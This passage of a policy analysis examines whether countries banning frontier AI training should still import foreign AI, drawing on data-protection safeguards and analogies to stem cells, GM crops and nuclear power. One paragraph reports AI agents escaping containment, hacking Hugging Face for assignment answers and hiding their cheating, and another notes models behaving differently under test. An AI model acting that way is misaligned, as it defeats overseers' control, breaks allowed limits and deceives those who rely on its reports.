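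A court in a private lawsuit can also override a supplier's promise to delete data. In May 2025 a judge in the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order, which lasted until September, did not affect business customers with a zero-retention agreement, because OpenAI did not store their data.

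### Which safeguards work against which worry?

Storing data inside the country makes it easier for local regulators to inspect the supplier and enforce privacy law. It doesn't stop a foreign state with legal power over the supplier from demanding the data, as the US can under the CLOUD Act. Singh and Sengupta add that strict localisation rules can deprive developers of varied and multilingual data.

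Under a zero-retention agreement, the supplier deletes the prompt and the answer as soon as it replies, leaving nothing for a hacker to steal or a court to demand later. An intelligence agency could still try to collect messages in transit. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* warns that such agreements may not cover usage data and safety signals, and don't settle which country's law applies.

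Suppliers are reluctant to offer zero data retention for their most capable models, where they most want to check for misuse. Anthropic gives eligible customers a temporary exemption from its 30-day retention rule while it introduces a system that keeps the monitoring data in the customer's cloud. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, in which software scans for patterns of misuse and reports only the type and severity of a problem to OpenAI. OpenAI is also developing an option to encrypt customers' stored data with keys that only the customer holds.

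Customer-held keys protect stored data well. If an American court demanded the files, OpenAI could hand over only encrypted text. But the model needs readable text to work, so the keys don't protect data while it is being processed.

Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. The processor keeps the data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area that the cloud company's staff can't read. Before sending anything, the hospital's software requests from the chip a signed statement of which program it is running, and releases the key only if the program is the expected one. If a government forced the supplier to add a spying tool, the signed statement should change and the hospital's software would not connect.

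The hospital then has to trust the chipmaker, usually Nvidia, Intel or AMD, all American. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which a cloud company has. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without ever decrypting it, would remove the need to trust the chipmaker, but it is far too slow for frontier models.

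| Safeguard | Privacy | Access by a foreign state | Loss of valuable data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage inside the country | Some help | Little help if the supplier is foreign | Little help |
| Contract that forbids training | Some help | No help | Strong |
| Zero retention | Strong | Strong for old data, weak for live collection | Strong |
| Customer-held keys | Strong for stored data | Strong for stored data | Strong for stored data |
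| Confidential computing | Strong | Strong, unless someone breaks or weakens the chip | Strong |
| Open-weight model on the customer's own computers | Depends on the customer's security | Strong | Strong |

For most hospital work, zero retention and a contract that bars training on the data are probably enough, since the main risks are leaks and careless reuse. A foreign ministry should assume that a determined state will try to get its data, so it should run an open model on its own computers, even if that model is some months behind the frontier.

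### What a development ban changes

A Norwegian ban on frontier training would not send any more patient records abroad, because Norwegian hospitals already use foreign models. Many European organisations also keep their files and email with American cloud companies. If a hospital's records are already on Microsoft's servers, sending some of them to an American model adds fairly little to what the American government could demand. Norway's use of foreign cloud services creates this exposure with or without the ban.

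In a country that has its own developers, the extra exposure is:

extra exposure = share of AI work that domestic models would have done × share of that work that moves to foreign hosted services

Suppose that French models would have done 10 per cent of France's AI work, and that after a ban 60 per cent of that work moves to American services while the rest stays on open models in French data centres. The ban then sends another 6 per cent of the country's AI work abroad, in addition to the 90 per cent already going there. These figures are invented, but American platforms already dominate chatbot traffic in most of the ASEAN+3 economies, so in most countries the share already going abroad would probably be much larger than the share added by a ban. Even the 10 per cent assumed for French models may be too high, because Mistral also sells its models through American clouds.

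The extra 6 per cent could include the most sensitive work, since ministries and defence companies have the best reasons to choose a French supplier. That share would also grow as the last legal French model became outdated. If the EU adopted strict rules for public cloud services as well, a French agency might be unable to use American models and have no new French ones. It would then depend on open models, many of them Chinese, but its data would stay in France.

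A ban would also weaken the argument for reserving data for domestic companies, because nobody in the country could use it to train a frontier model. The country could still use its medical records, for example, for research or to fine-tune smaller models, where the law allows it.

The United States would face the largest change, because nearly all its AI work now goes to suppliers under its own law. Once Chinese models overtook the last American ones, hospitals that subscribed to the Chinese models would send patient data to companies subject to China's intelligence law. A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 already restricts contracts that give Chinese suppliers access to health data on more than 10,000 Americans. Such contracts must meet security requirements that would be hard to satisfy with a hosted model, because the model has to read patients' notes.

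Americans could use Chinese open-weight models without sending data to China. Amazon or Microsoft could run them in Ohio under American law, on chips that were used for training before the ban. If Chinese developers offered their best models only as hosted services, American hospitals would have to choose between an older model hosted in the United States and a better one hosted in China.

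## How have bans on making but not importing worked for other products?

Several countries ban making a product that they still import, and some of these bans have lasted for decades. Germany forbids scientists to derive stem cells from human embryos but lets them import certain older stem cell lines. Most EU countries grow no genetically modified crops but import modified soy to feed their animals. Austria voted against nuclear power in 1978 but still trades electricity with neighbours that have reactors. In all three cases, users kept most of what they wanted. Germany's exit from nuclear power was much more expensive than these bans, mainly because its power stations burned more coal. AI improves faster than any of these products and fewer countries supply it, so their history is only partly reassuring.

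### Embryonic stem cells in Germany

Embryonic stem cells can become any kind of cell in the body, and researchers use them to study diseases and develop treatments. Scientists take the cells from embryos a few days old, which destroys the embryos. The cells then multiply indefinitely in the laboratory, and the descendants of one embryo's cells are called a line.

Since 1991, Germany's Embryo Protection Act has forbidden deriving stem cell lines from embryos, but it did not mention lines that scientists had derived abroad. In 2000 the researcher Oliver Brüstle applied for public funding for a project that needed imported cells. The legal scholar Taupitz writes in *The German Stem Cell Act* that some people took the omission as permission and others as an oversight. In January 2002 parliament rejected both a complete import ban and a fairly liberal proposal, and chose to allow imports under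 strict conditions.

The Bundestag's *Stem Cell Act* (2002) bans imports of embryonic stem cells, except for research on lines derived before 1 January 2002. The embryos must have been left over from fertility treatment and obtained without payment. Researchers must show that the work is important and cannot be done with other cells. Anyone who imports cells without approval risks up to three years in prison.

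One of the Act's stated purposes is to prevent German demand from causing scientists abroad to destroy embryos. If a laboratory in Bonn could order any stem cell line, a foreign company might destroy more embryos to supply it. Restricting the laboratory to lines older than the law prevents this, because the embryos used to make them have already been destroyed. The restriction works only if suppliers expect the cutoff date not to change. Otherwise they could make new lines and wait for Germany to admit them.

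Scientists had grown the permitted lines on layers of animal cells, so using them in patients risked infection, and by 2008 some had acquired genetic changes. Taupitz adds that foreign suppliers' contracts usually gave the suppliers part ownership of German results and access to unpublished data. Some newer lines came without these terms, but the cut-off date barred Germans from using them, which strengthened foreign monopolies. A scientist in Germany also risked prosecution for working closely with a foreign colleague who used newer lines, even if the colleague's work was legal where it took place.

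The Bundestag considered five bills, which ranged from abolishing the date to banning all imports. In April 2008 it voted by 346 to 228 to move the date to 1 May 2007 and to limit the law to cells located in Germany. Taupitz believes legislators picked that day because a parliamentary committee held a hearing on the subject on 9 May 2007, after which a foreign laboratory could in theory have made new lines in the hope of selling them to Germans. He considers this far-fetched, since the German market was small.

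Research continued under both dates. The German federal government (Bundesregierung, 2025) counts 191 approvals between 2002 and 2023, held by about 100 research groups at 52 institutions. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Löser, Kobold and colleagues, 2012) found that German scientists published more papers using the cells in 2011 than in 2007, and that their papers were cited more often than the world average. However, parliament relaxed the law during that period, so the reform may have caused the increase. Some of the research also came from the Robert Koch Institute, the agency that approves the imports.

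The best recent evidence is ZES's *23. Tätigkeitsbericht der Zentralen Ethik-Kommission für Stammzellenforschung* (2026), the annual report of the commission that reviews each application. Most approved projects use H1 and H9, two lines from 1998, as does much research in countries without a cut-off date. The rule badly hurts a minority of projects. In 2025 a German-Israeli team could not use modified cells from a line published in 2010. Most lines made to the standards for treating patients are also too new. Because the exception covers only research, German companies may not make treatments from any embryonic stem cells, even if German scientists did the research. Scientists worldwide had announced 69 clinical trials based on such cells by the end of 2025.

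ZES concludes that the date has no recognisable benefit, since foreign scientists derived hundreds of new lines after it. But the law was meant to prevent only the embryo destruction that German buyers would cause, and lines made for other customers are weak evidence about that. A stronger argument, which Taupitz also makes, is that one line can supply any number of laboratories. German orders would therefore hardly have required more embryos, so the date has probably prevented very little harm.

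Critics accused the legislators of a moral double standard. Defenders replied that using something is different from producing it, and that German fertility clinics already relied on embryo research done abroad. The law was a political compromise. Hermann Barth of Germany's National Ethics Council wrote in 2007, in a passage quoted by DW, that both sides had "set aside their own, more far-reaching convictions". Taupitz credits the Act with calming the dispute for quite some time. Scientists still want to change the law. In July 2026 the Allianz der Wissenschaftsorganisationen, an alliance of Germany's main research organisations, complained in a lobbying entry, *Modernisierung der Regelungen für embryonale Stammzellforschung* (2026), that scientists may use only imported and often outdated stem cell lines.

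### Modified crops in the European Union

EU farmers may grow only one genetically modified crop, MON810, a maize that produces a protein toxic to certain caterpillars. The EU approved it in 1998. Since 2015, member countries have been able to opt out of growing it without proving that it is dangerous, for instance on grounds of farming or land-use policy. *Note d’appui scientifique et technique* (2026), by the French food safety agency Anses, reports that 19 countries asked to be excluded.

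EU farmers planted 70,317 hectares of MON810 maize in 2024, up from 48,225 the year before, and all but 906 hectares were in Spain. Portugal's agriculture authority, DGAV (2026), counted only 575 hectares in Portugal in 2025. ISAAA, an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology, cites a 2020 American government report that put the EU total higher, at 112,000 hectares, which was still only 1 per cent of the EU's maize.

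The EU imports far more soy than it grows. Williams' *EU soybean imports seen at 13.7M tons in 2026/27* reports a US Department of Agriculture forecast of 13.7 million tonnes of soybean imports, compared with an expected EU harvest of 3 million tonnes. The EU also imports soybean meal, the protein-rich feed left after the oil is removed. Tridge's *The European Union in the 2025/26 marketing year reduced the import* (2025) reports meal imports of 8.83 million tonnes between July and 21 December 2025, a rate of about 18 million a year. Henard, Rehder and Williams (2012) wrote in *Agricultural Biotechnology Annual* that nearly all the imported soy came from genetically modified varieties. That is probably still true, because these varieties cover more than 90% of the soy fields in Brazil, Argentina and the United States.

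Each genetically modified crop needs EU approval before anyone can import it. The European Food Safety Authority assesses it, and then the member countries vote. They usually fail to reach the required majority either way, which leaves the decision to the European Commission. Fertilizer Daily's *EU clears four genetically engineered crops for import* (2026) describes this happening again in April with a soybean, a maize and two kinds of cotton. Governments that oppose modified crops can therefore get modified feed without voting to approve it. Shoppers rarely notice the feed, because EU law requires a label on modified food but not on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate modified feed.

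The ban costs arable farmers money, but the total is small relative to the EU's economy. In a study published in 2008, economists at the European Commission's research centre surveyed about 400 Spanish maize farmers. Around Zaragoza, where caterpillars do a lot of damage, farmers who grew MON810 had yields about 12 per cent higher and earned roughly €120 more per hectare. Those in the other two areas surveyed gained little. In 2011, a team led by Julian Park at the University of Reading used results from countries that grow modified crops to estimate that EU farmers lose between €443 million and €929 million a year, less than 0.01 per cent of the EU's GDP at the time.

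Livestock farmers avoid most of the cost because they can buy genetically modified feed at world prices. OFI Magazine's *EU soyabean meal imports signal another year of strong demand* reports that imported meal averaged less than $400 a tonne in 2024/25, down from a peak of $550 two years before, and that the EU used more of it than in any year since 2008/09. The industry that developed new crops did worse. Henard and colleagues describe the EU as a leader in this research until the 1990s, but in 2012 the German company BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina, citing a lack of acceptance in Europe.

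Slow approvals can interrupt the imports. In 2009 European ports turned away American soy shipments because they contained traces of modified maize that farmers could grow in the United States but the EU had not yet approved. Feed companies warned of shortages, and in 2011 the EU began to allow traces of up to 0.1 per cent in feed.

The EU answers the charge of inconsistency by saying that growing a crop and eating it carry different risks. A modified plant can spread its genes to neighbouring fields, while soybean meal can't. Anses gives the example of teosinte, a wild relative of maize that grows as a weed in Spain. Researchers there have crossed it with MON810 and produced plants that make the same toxin. The EU's answer covers harm near the field, but not any harm that modified soy does in Brazil. In 2015 the Commission proposed letting countries ban the use of imported modified food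 and feed as well. The European Parliament rejected this by 577 votes to 75, partly because it was concerned about the supply of feed.

### Nuclear power in Austria and Germany

Austria finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, before holding a referendum on whether to switch it on. On 5 November 1978, 50.5 per cent voted no, a margin of about 30,000 votes. Parliament then passed a law against generating electricity from nuclear fission, and in 1999 it put the ban in the constitution. The reasons for the ban were the danger of an accident and the lack of a safe place for the waste. By most estimates, the unused plant cost about €1 billion.

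Austria's ban on producing nuclear power did not cover imports. The country gets most of its electricity from rivers, but in most years since 2001 it has imported more electricity than it exported, much of it from Germany and the Czech Republic, which had reactors. Nobody can separate nuclear electricity from the rest once it is in the grid. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, campaigners called the country hypocritical, and the government responded with rules about certificates.

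A European power station receives one certificate, called a guarantee of origin, for each megawatt-hour it generates from a registered source, and can sell the certificate separately from the electricity. Since 2015, Austrian suppliers have needed certificates for all the electricity they sell to consumers. A supplier in Vienna can buy 1,000 megawatt-hours on the power exchange, some generated by a Czech reactor, and 1,000 certificates from a Norwegian dam. Its customers' bills then list the electricity as hydropower. The certificates have often cost less than €1 per megawatt-hour, compared with €50 or more for the electricity. The rule satisfied many voters at little cost, but it barely affects how much the Czech reactor runs.

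Germany closed a nuclear industry that was already operating, shutting eight of its 17 reactors after Fukushima and the last three in April 2023. *Green governments* (2020), a study of politics in a German state, observes that Germany could remove this capacity because its grid is well connected to the rest of Europe. Germany exported more electricity than it imported for two decades, then became a net importer in 2023, and some of the imports come from French reactors.

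Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated the cost of Germany's reactor closures up to 2017. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data to predict each power station's output from demand, fuel prices and nuclear generation. They then compared what had happened with the model's predictions for a Germany that had kept the reactors open. Coal had replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and imports had replaced much of the rest. Their 2019 working paper put the cost at $12 billion a year, about 0.3 per cent of Germany's GDP. More than 70 per cent of that came from air pollution, which they estimated had killed about 1,100 more people each year. The version published in 2022 gave a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion, which still exceeded their estimates of the benefit from fewer accidents and less waste.

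The comparison assumes that Germany would have built just as many wind and solar farms if it had kept the reactors. If the phase-out encouraged it to build more, the comparison overstates the cost. The German government also agreed in 2021 to pay four power companies €2.4 billion in compensation.

Germany has responded less strongly than Austria to the charge of inconsistency. It pressed France and Belgium to close old reactors near the border, but it never restricted imports of nuclear power, which would be very difficult in the EU's common electricity market. Factories in Gronau and Lingen still enrich uranium and make fuel for reactors abroad.

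### Fur farming in Britain

Parliament banned fur farming in England and Wales in 2000, and Scotland and Northern Ireland soon followed. The government justified the ban on grounds of public morality, arguing that it was wrong to keep and kill animals mainly for their fur. Only about a dozen mink farms were left, and the government compensated their owners. Shops could go on selling foreign fur, and Britain still imports tens of millions of pounds' worth a year. While Britain was in the EU, governments could say that common trade rules prevented a wider ban. They lost that excuse after Brexit, but fur imports remain legal.

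### How far does AI resemble these products?

| Product | Where the harm falls | Can the buyer store it? | Suppliers | Speed of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryonic stem cells | On embryos, wherever scientists derive the cells | Yes, frozen for decades | Laboratories in many countries | Slow: lines from 1998 are still standard |
| Modified soy | Mostly near the fields | Yes, for months | Several large exporting countries | Slow |
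| Nuclear electricity | Near the reactor and downwind | Only briefly, in batteries and reservoirs | Any connected neighbour, with any kind of power station | None: a kilowatt-hour stays the same |
| Frontier AI | Worldwide, if developers lose control | Open-weight models yes, hosted services no | Chiefly the United States and China | About 14 points a year on the Epoch index |

Austria made its people somewhat safer by never switching on its nuclear reactor at Zwentendorf, even though a Czech nuclear plant stands about 50 kilometres from the border. A ban on training frontier models gives much less protection against losing control of AI, because a system trained in California could do damage in Vienna as easily as in San Francisco. The Austrian and EU argument that a country may refuse a local danger and still buy the product therefore suits complaints about data centres' noise and electricity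 use better than fears of superintelligence.

The German stem cell law is the closest model for a country that fears what its purchases of AI services would cause abroad, because German lawmakers had the same worry about stem cells. The law shows that a legislature can allow people to buy a product while banning them from helping to make it. A scientist in Germany may use an approved foreign stem cell line but commits a crime by taking part in deriving a new one, wherever that happens. A country could draw the same line between subscribing to a foreign AI model and helping to train one. The rule would need to be precise, because before 2008 scientists in Germany avoided even legal foreign projects when they weren't sure what the law covered.

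A country can store and copy an open-weight model, as it can a stem cell line. A hosted service is more like imported electricity, but with a less reliable fallback. When a cable from one neighbour fails, Austria can get equally good electricity by buying from others or generating more at its own dams. A company that loses access to Claude has to use a weaker or at least different model.

Soy buyers can also change suppliers easily, because Brazil and the United States compete to sell nearly identical beans. According to UFOP, a German association of oilseed growers, Brazil sold the EU about twice as many soybeans as the United States did between July and early October 2025. By 21 December, after the American harvest, the United States was ahead, according to Tridge. An American importer of frontier AI, by contrast, would have only China to buy from.

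The biggest difference is that AI models go out of date much faster. German scientists can do good work with cells from 1998, whereas few companies would want to rely on a language model even three years old. Any delay in admitting imports is therefore far more harmful. EU approval of a modified crop often takes several years. If a country took three years to approve each foreign AI model, its users would be 42 points behind the frontier at the recent pace. A German-style cut-off date for AI would have a similar effect, and the gap would grow every year. A country that wants to check foreign models would have to do it in weeks.

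Restricting imports can also leave buyers with worse terms. German scientists, for example, could use only old embryonic stem cell lines that came with restrictive contracts. A government that approved just two or three foreign AI models would give their suppliers the same bargaining power.

Politically, these cases are more encouraging for supporters of importing. Voters and governments have tolerated each policy for more than 20 years, despite regular accusations of hypocrisy. Cheap feed and reliable electricity from abroad reduced the pressure to repeal the bans, and good foreign AI would probably do the same.

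But none of these countries was the world's main producer of what it banned. American companies went on developing modified crops after the EU turned against them, and Austria's vote did not slow the construction of reactors elsewhere. These cases are therefore a better guide for Norway or France than for the United States. The German nuclear phase-out is a more useful comparison for a large producer, because the harm it did depended mainly on what replaced the lost output. Germany turned to coal, which was more harmful than nuclear power. Americans who switched to Chinese models could face a similar problem if the developers of those models took fewer precautions.

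## Does buying foreign AI contradict the reasons for the ban?

The answer depends on the purpose of the ban. A country that bans frontier training to spare its residents the noise and electricity use of data centres can buy foreign AI without contradicting itself. A country that fears a global catastrophe will find its purchases harder to justify, because they help pay for the next model. For most countries this effect is very small. If Japan stopped buying, American developers would probably be delayed by less than two weeks. But Americans spend so much on AI that their purchases could finance a large part of China's frontier development after an American ban.

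### The charge as an argument

A critic of importing could argue as follows:

1. Developing frontier AI endangers everyone, wherever it happens.
2. Buying frontier AI pays for more of that development.
3. A country should not pay for something it forbids as too dangerous.
4. Therefore, a country that forbids frontier development should not buy frontier AI.

The first three statements imply the last, so a defender of importing must reject or weaken at least one of the three.

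People who want a ban because they fear losing control of AI believe that development endangers everyone. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent, and that a developer anywhere could cause it. But some developers may be more dangerous than others. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes moving most of the largest training runs into one American-led project shared with allies. If that project took better precautions than competing companies do, a country could ban training at home, buy from the project and argue that its spending made the world safer.

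A country can reasonably buy something it forbids at home, such as genetically modified soy, if the danger stays near the producer, so the rule against paying for what one forbids is too strict. But this doesn't justify buying foreign AI if the danger is a loss of control, which could harm the buyer however far away the AI is developed.

### What the ban is for

Some bans aim to prevent domestic harms. When Representative Ocasio-Cortez announced the data centre moratorium with Senator Sanders, she complained of surveillance by immigration agents, sexually explicit deepfakes and rising electricity bills, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The announcement also warned of hundreds of millions of lost jobs. Only the electricity bills depend on where the data centres are. The other harms come from using AI, so a country that stopped developing AI to prevent them but kept importing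 it would still suffer nearly all of them.

Other people refuse to take part in developing frontier AI, as a pacifist refuses to make weapons even if someone else will make them. Their objection extends to buying foreign AI only if buying it counts as taking part. The philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree, which depends on how much a person contributes to a wrong and whether they share its purpose. A hospital that pays for AI summaries of patients' notes does not share a developer's aim of building superintelligence, but it knowingly contributes money. It would contribute almost nothing if it downloaded an open-weight model for free instead.

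A country might also ban development to encourage a treaty. Its ban would persuade other governments mainly if it gave up something valuable, and Norway would give up very little. The United States would give up one of its most valuable industries, so its ban would impress other governments even if Americans kept buying AI from abroad. Imports could also help by reducing the sacrifice enough for other countries to copy the ban. Leahy and Alfour doubt that rivals would follow an example. They support national bans on superintelligence, but want limits on chips and existing AI systems to start only when enough countries have joined.

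The charge of contradiction is most serious for a country that banned AI development to prevent a global catastrophe, because the ban serves that purpose only if it reduces development worldwide.

### How much development moves abroad?

Leakage is the part of an activity stopped by a national ban that reappears in other countries:

leakage = rise in development abroad ÷ fall in development at home

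Suppose a country's companies would have used 100 units of computation for frontier training next year, and the ban stops all of it at home. The companies move 45 units to data centres abroad. Foreign rivals win the companies' old customers and so use 15 more units for training than they otherwise would have. Leakage is then 60 per cent, and world development falls by 40 units.

If the country bans imports too, the rivals win only the companies' customers in other countries and train 5 extra units instead of 15, so leakage falls to 50 per cent. In this invented example, importing sets back the ban's aim a quarter as much as companies would by moving 40 units abroad.

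Economists use the same measure for climate policy. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion reviewed 25 studies in 2014 and found average leakage of about 14 per cent when a group of countries cut emissions without taxing imports. Leakage could be higher for AI, because a company can move a model's parameters far more easily than a steelworks. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that OpenAI has warned that development could move to countries with little oversight. OpenAI has an interest in making that warning. Nobody seems to have measured leakage for frontier AI.

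Leakage could even be negative, because Chinese developers learn from the answers of American models and an American ban might slow them down. But even with zero leakage, a national ban would not stay effective for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months after an American pause began.

Most countries have no frontier AI training to stop, so a ban on development would have no direct effect there. If Norway passed one, its effect on AI development worldwide would depend almost entirely on what AI services Norway bought from abroad.

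### How much would one importer's withdrawal slow developers?

Revenue matters to developers because computing power is expensive. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that growth in revenue and funding has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their computing power faster than the world as a whole.

In 2025, customers paid for less than half of Anthropic's training. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* puts the company's revenue at $4.5 billion and the cost of running models for customers at $2.7 billion. The remaining $1.8 billion covered at most 44 per cent of the $4.1 billion spent on training, and investors had to cover the rest. Customers pay for much more now. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure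 Expense* (2026).

A country's withdrawal would leave developers with a smaller budget, so they would reach each level of spending a little later. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on computing grows fourfold each year. At that pace:

delay in years = ln(1 ÷ (1 − share of budget lost)) ÷ ln(4)

The table roughly estimates each country's share of revenue from its share of visits to ChatGPT. For all customers outside the United States, it uses Anthropic's 2025 figure of one third.

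| Who stops buying | Share of revenue | Delay if customers pay for 44% of training | Delay if the whole budget shrinks with revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 0.5% | 15 hours | 1.4 days |
| Japan | 4.2% | 5 days | 11 days |
| All customers outside the United States | 33% | 6 weeks | 3.5 months |

The last column fits 2026 better, since customers now pay enough to cover the computing bill. It also accounts for investors, who would put in less money if they expected lower sales. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 25 times its annualised revenue, so investors are paying for expected growth in sales.

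In the short run, the delay could be close to zero. Anthropic has $131 billion in hand, and *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company largely cannot cancel $518 billion of its computing commitments. If Japanese customers left, Anthropic would still have to pay for the chips that had served them. It could resell the capacity at a lower price or use it for training, which might speed up the next model for a while.

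Developers also replace lost customers quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of the year and late August. At that rate, the two companies added revenue equal to Japan's share about every eight days. Growth has since slowed. *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports no growth at OpenAI in two months, so a lost customer now matters somewhat more.

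The United States would have a much larger effect. Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates that the company's annualised revenue reached $80 billion in October 2026. If two thirds of that came from Americans, as in 2025, they were spending about $53 billion a year on Anthropic's models alone. If half of this money went to Chinese hosted services after an American ban, and those services had a gross margin of 40 per cent, like Anthropic's in 2025, Chinese developers would have nearly $11 billion a year left after paying to serve Americans. That is almost as much as the $12.4 billion private investors put into Chinese AI in a year. A shortage of chips would limit how much training the money could buy, but the United States would be financing the main remaining source of the catastrophe it had banned development to prevent. Americans could avoid this by running Chinese open-weight models on their own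 computers.

### Does a small effect excuse the buyer?

Small countries can reply that refusing to buy would hurt them a great deal and change almost nothing. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) similarly warns that very strict British regulation could deny people the benefits of AI without reducing global risks much.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan answered this kind of excuse in 2011. Suppose a developer orders another block of chips for every $1 billion of sales. A customer who spends $1 million has a one in a thousand chance of triggering an order, so on average the purchase adds a thousandth of a block. Another philosopher, Mark Budolfson, objected that real suppliers have slack, which can make the chance far lower than the average implies. Anthropic's cash and fixed commitments give it a lot of slack for the next few years. Over a decade, though, sales will probably determine how many chips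 it buys, which makes Kagan's argument more convincing.

The size of the danger also matters. Suppose that each extra year for safety research lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. A delay of five days would lower it by about one in 7,300, which, with 8.2 billion people alive, would save 1.1 million lives on average. At $10 million per life, close to the value that American agencies use, the delay is worth $11 trillion. If AI adds 5 per cent to Japan's income, the gains would take about 50 years to reach that amount.

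On these numbers, Japan should stop buying, but that result depends almost entirely on the invented percentage point. If a year of delay were worth a hundredth as much, five days would be worth only six months of Japan's benefit, and Japan should keep buying. Scher and colleagues think that even a five-year pause might not be long enough, which gives some reason to doubt that a few days would help. Still, someone who wants a ban because the danger is enormous would need to do this kind of calculation before dismissing a small increase in that danger. Japan might also find a cheaper way to reduce the risk by the same amount, such as funding safety research.

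### Is using a finished model different from building a new one?

Another reply is that the ban concerns stronger models, and using an existing model does not create a stronger one. But paying for an existing model can help fund the development of stronger ones. A customer who subscribes to an old version of Claude pays the same company as one who subscribes to the newest, and that company decides how to spend the money.

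Running a model also has dangers. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. The agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. A country that connects imported agents to its banks and power stations accepts some risk of similar behaviour, even if it has never trained a model.

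Using AI can also contribute to its development, because researchers use today's models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. A domestic company that used Claude to design training methods and sold them to a foreign laboratory would advance frontier AI without training a model itself. The government could prevent this by forbidding research for foreign frontier developers, while still allowing hospitals and banks to use the same model.

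So the reply works best for models that are well tested, are weak enough to be fairly safe, and earn their developers little money. Older open-weight models often fit this description, but the newest hosted services do not.

### Can a customer make developers safer?

A country that buys foreign AI can set conditions for access to its market, but it loses that leverage if it stops buying. How much it can demand depends on how much developers earn there.

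If Japan accounted for 4.2 per cent of Anthropic's $80 billion in annual revenue, leaving would lose the company about $3.4 billion a year in sales, or $1.4 billion in gross profit at a 40 per cent margin. Anthropic would probably accept safety tests costing tens of millions of dollars to avoid that loss, but it would not give up training new models, on which most of its $1.5 trillion value depends. Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion from Anthropic's prospectus, that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

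The supplier's government may also resist. *From Turing to Tomorrow* notes that the Trump administration might treat foreign rules for American models as overreach. A country without its own developers also has less leverage, because its firms would suffer if the supplier left. Market access is therefore useful for getting better tests, faster accident reports and access for inspectors, but it is a poor way to get a pause unless importing countries act together.

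### Conditions on imports

A government can allow some AI imports and block others. The strictest rule that still allows some frontier AI is to admit only open-weight models that users can run within the country. This sends almost no money to developers, which answers the objection that imports fund further development. But users can remove an open model's safeguards, and nobody can recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

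A cut-off date, like the one in Germany's stem cell law, would admit only models released before it, so developers would earn nothing from the importing country for building new ones. However, suppliers normally retire old models, so within a few years there might be no permitted hosted services left. The government could instead admit each model a year after its release. Users would stay about 14 index points behind the frontier, but developers would still earn money from every new model, only later.

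A capability ceiling would admit any model that scored below a set level on tests. Unlike a cutoff date, it would admit cheap new models that can do what expensive ones did before, so customers would send less money abroad for the same work. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit training by capability, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. An importer has an easier job because it can test the finished model. Its testers could still miss capabilities, particularly if the model behaves differently when it detects a test or becomes more capable with new tools.

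Alternatively, the government could demand proof that the supplier's country has safety rules equal to its own. Taken literally, this would exclude every producer country, because none bans frontier development. A workable version would require similar testing, accident reporting and powers to withdraw a model. Even that would be hard to check for American suppliers, because the detailed US rules for reviewing new models are secret.

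A levy would keep imports open and raise money to reduce the danger. A 10 per cent levy on the upper estimate of Japan's payments to OpenAI would raise about $106 million a year. For comparison, Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the largest government bodies that test AI, had an annual budget of roughly £66 million in 2025. Japan would still be funding the developers who create the danger, but if its purchases bring dangerous AI forward by only five to eleven days, $100 million a year of good safety research could plausibly do more good than the purchases do harm.

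### What trade law allows

The WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services sold from one country to customers in another, including hosted AI. Its most-favoured-nation rule requires a member to treat services from all other members equally. Two other rules apply only in sectors where the member has made commitments: national treatment, which requires it to treat foreign services no worse than similar domestic ones, and market access, which forbids limits on the number of suppliers or the quantity of services. Many rich countries made broad commitments on computer services in the 1990s, before anyone sold language models, and lawyers could argue about whether those commitments cover the models.

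Aaronson warns in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* that governments that favour their own AI companies could violate trade norms of non-discrimination. A ban on development alone instead treats domestic developers worse than foreign ones, which GATS does not forbid. The legal problems begin when the country also restricts imports.

The closest precedent is a dispute over online gambling, in which Antigua challenged American laws against remote betting. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a ban on remote supply amounted to a quota of zero. GATS has exceptions for measures necessary to protect public morals, public order, or human life and health. The Appellate Body accepted that the American laws could protect public morals, but the United States lost because another law appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races. A country that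 barred powerful foreign models but let a domestic company sell equally powerful ones would have the same problem. A country that had first banned its own developers would have a much better defence, since it would be hard to accuse of protecting them.

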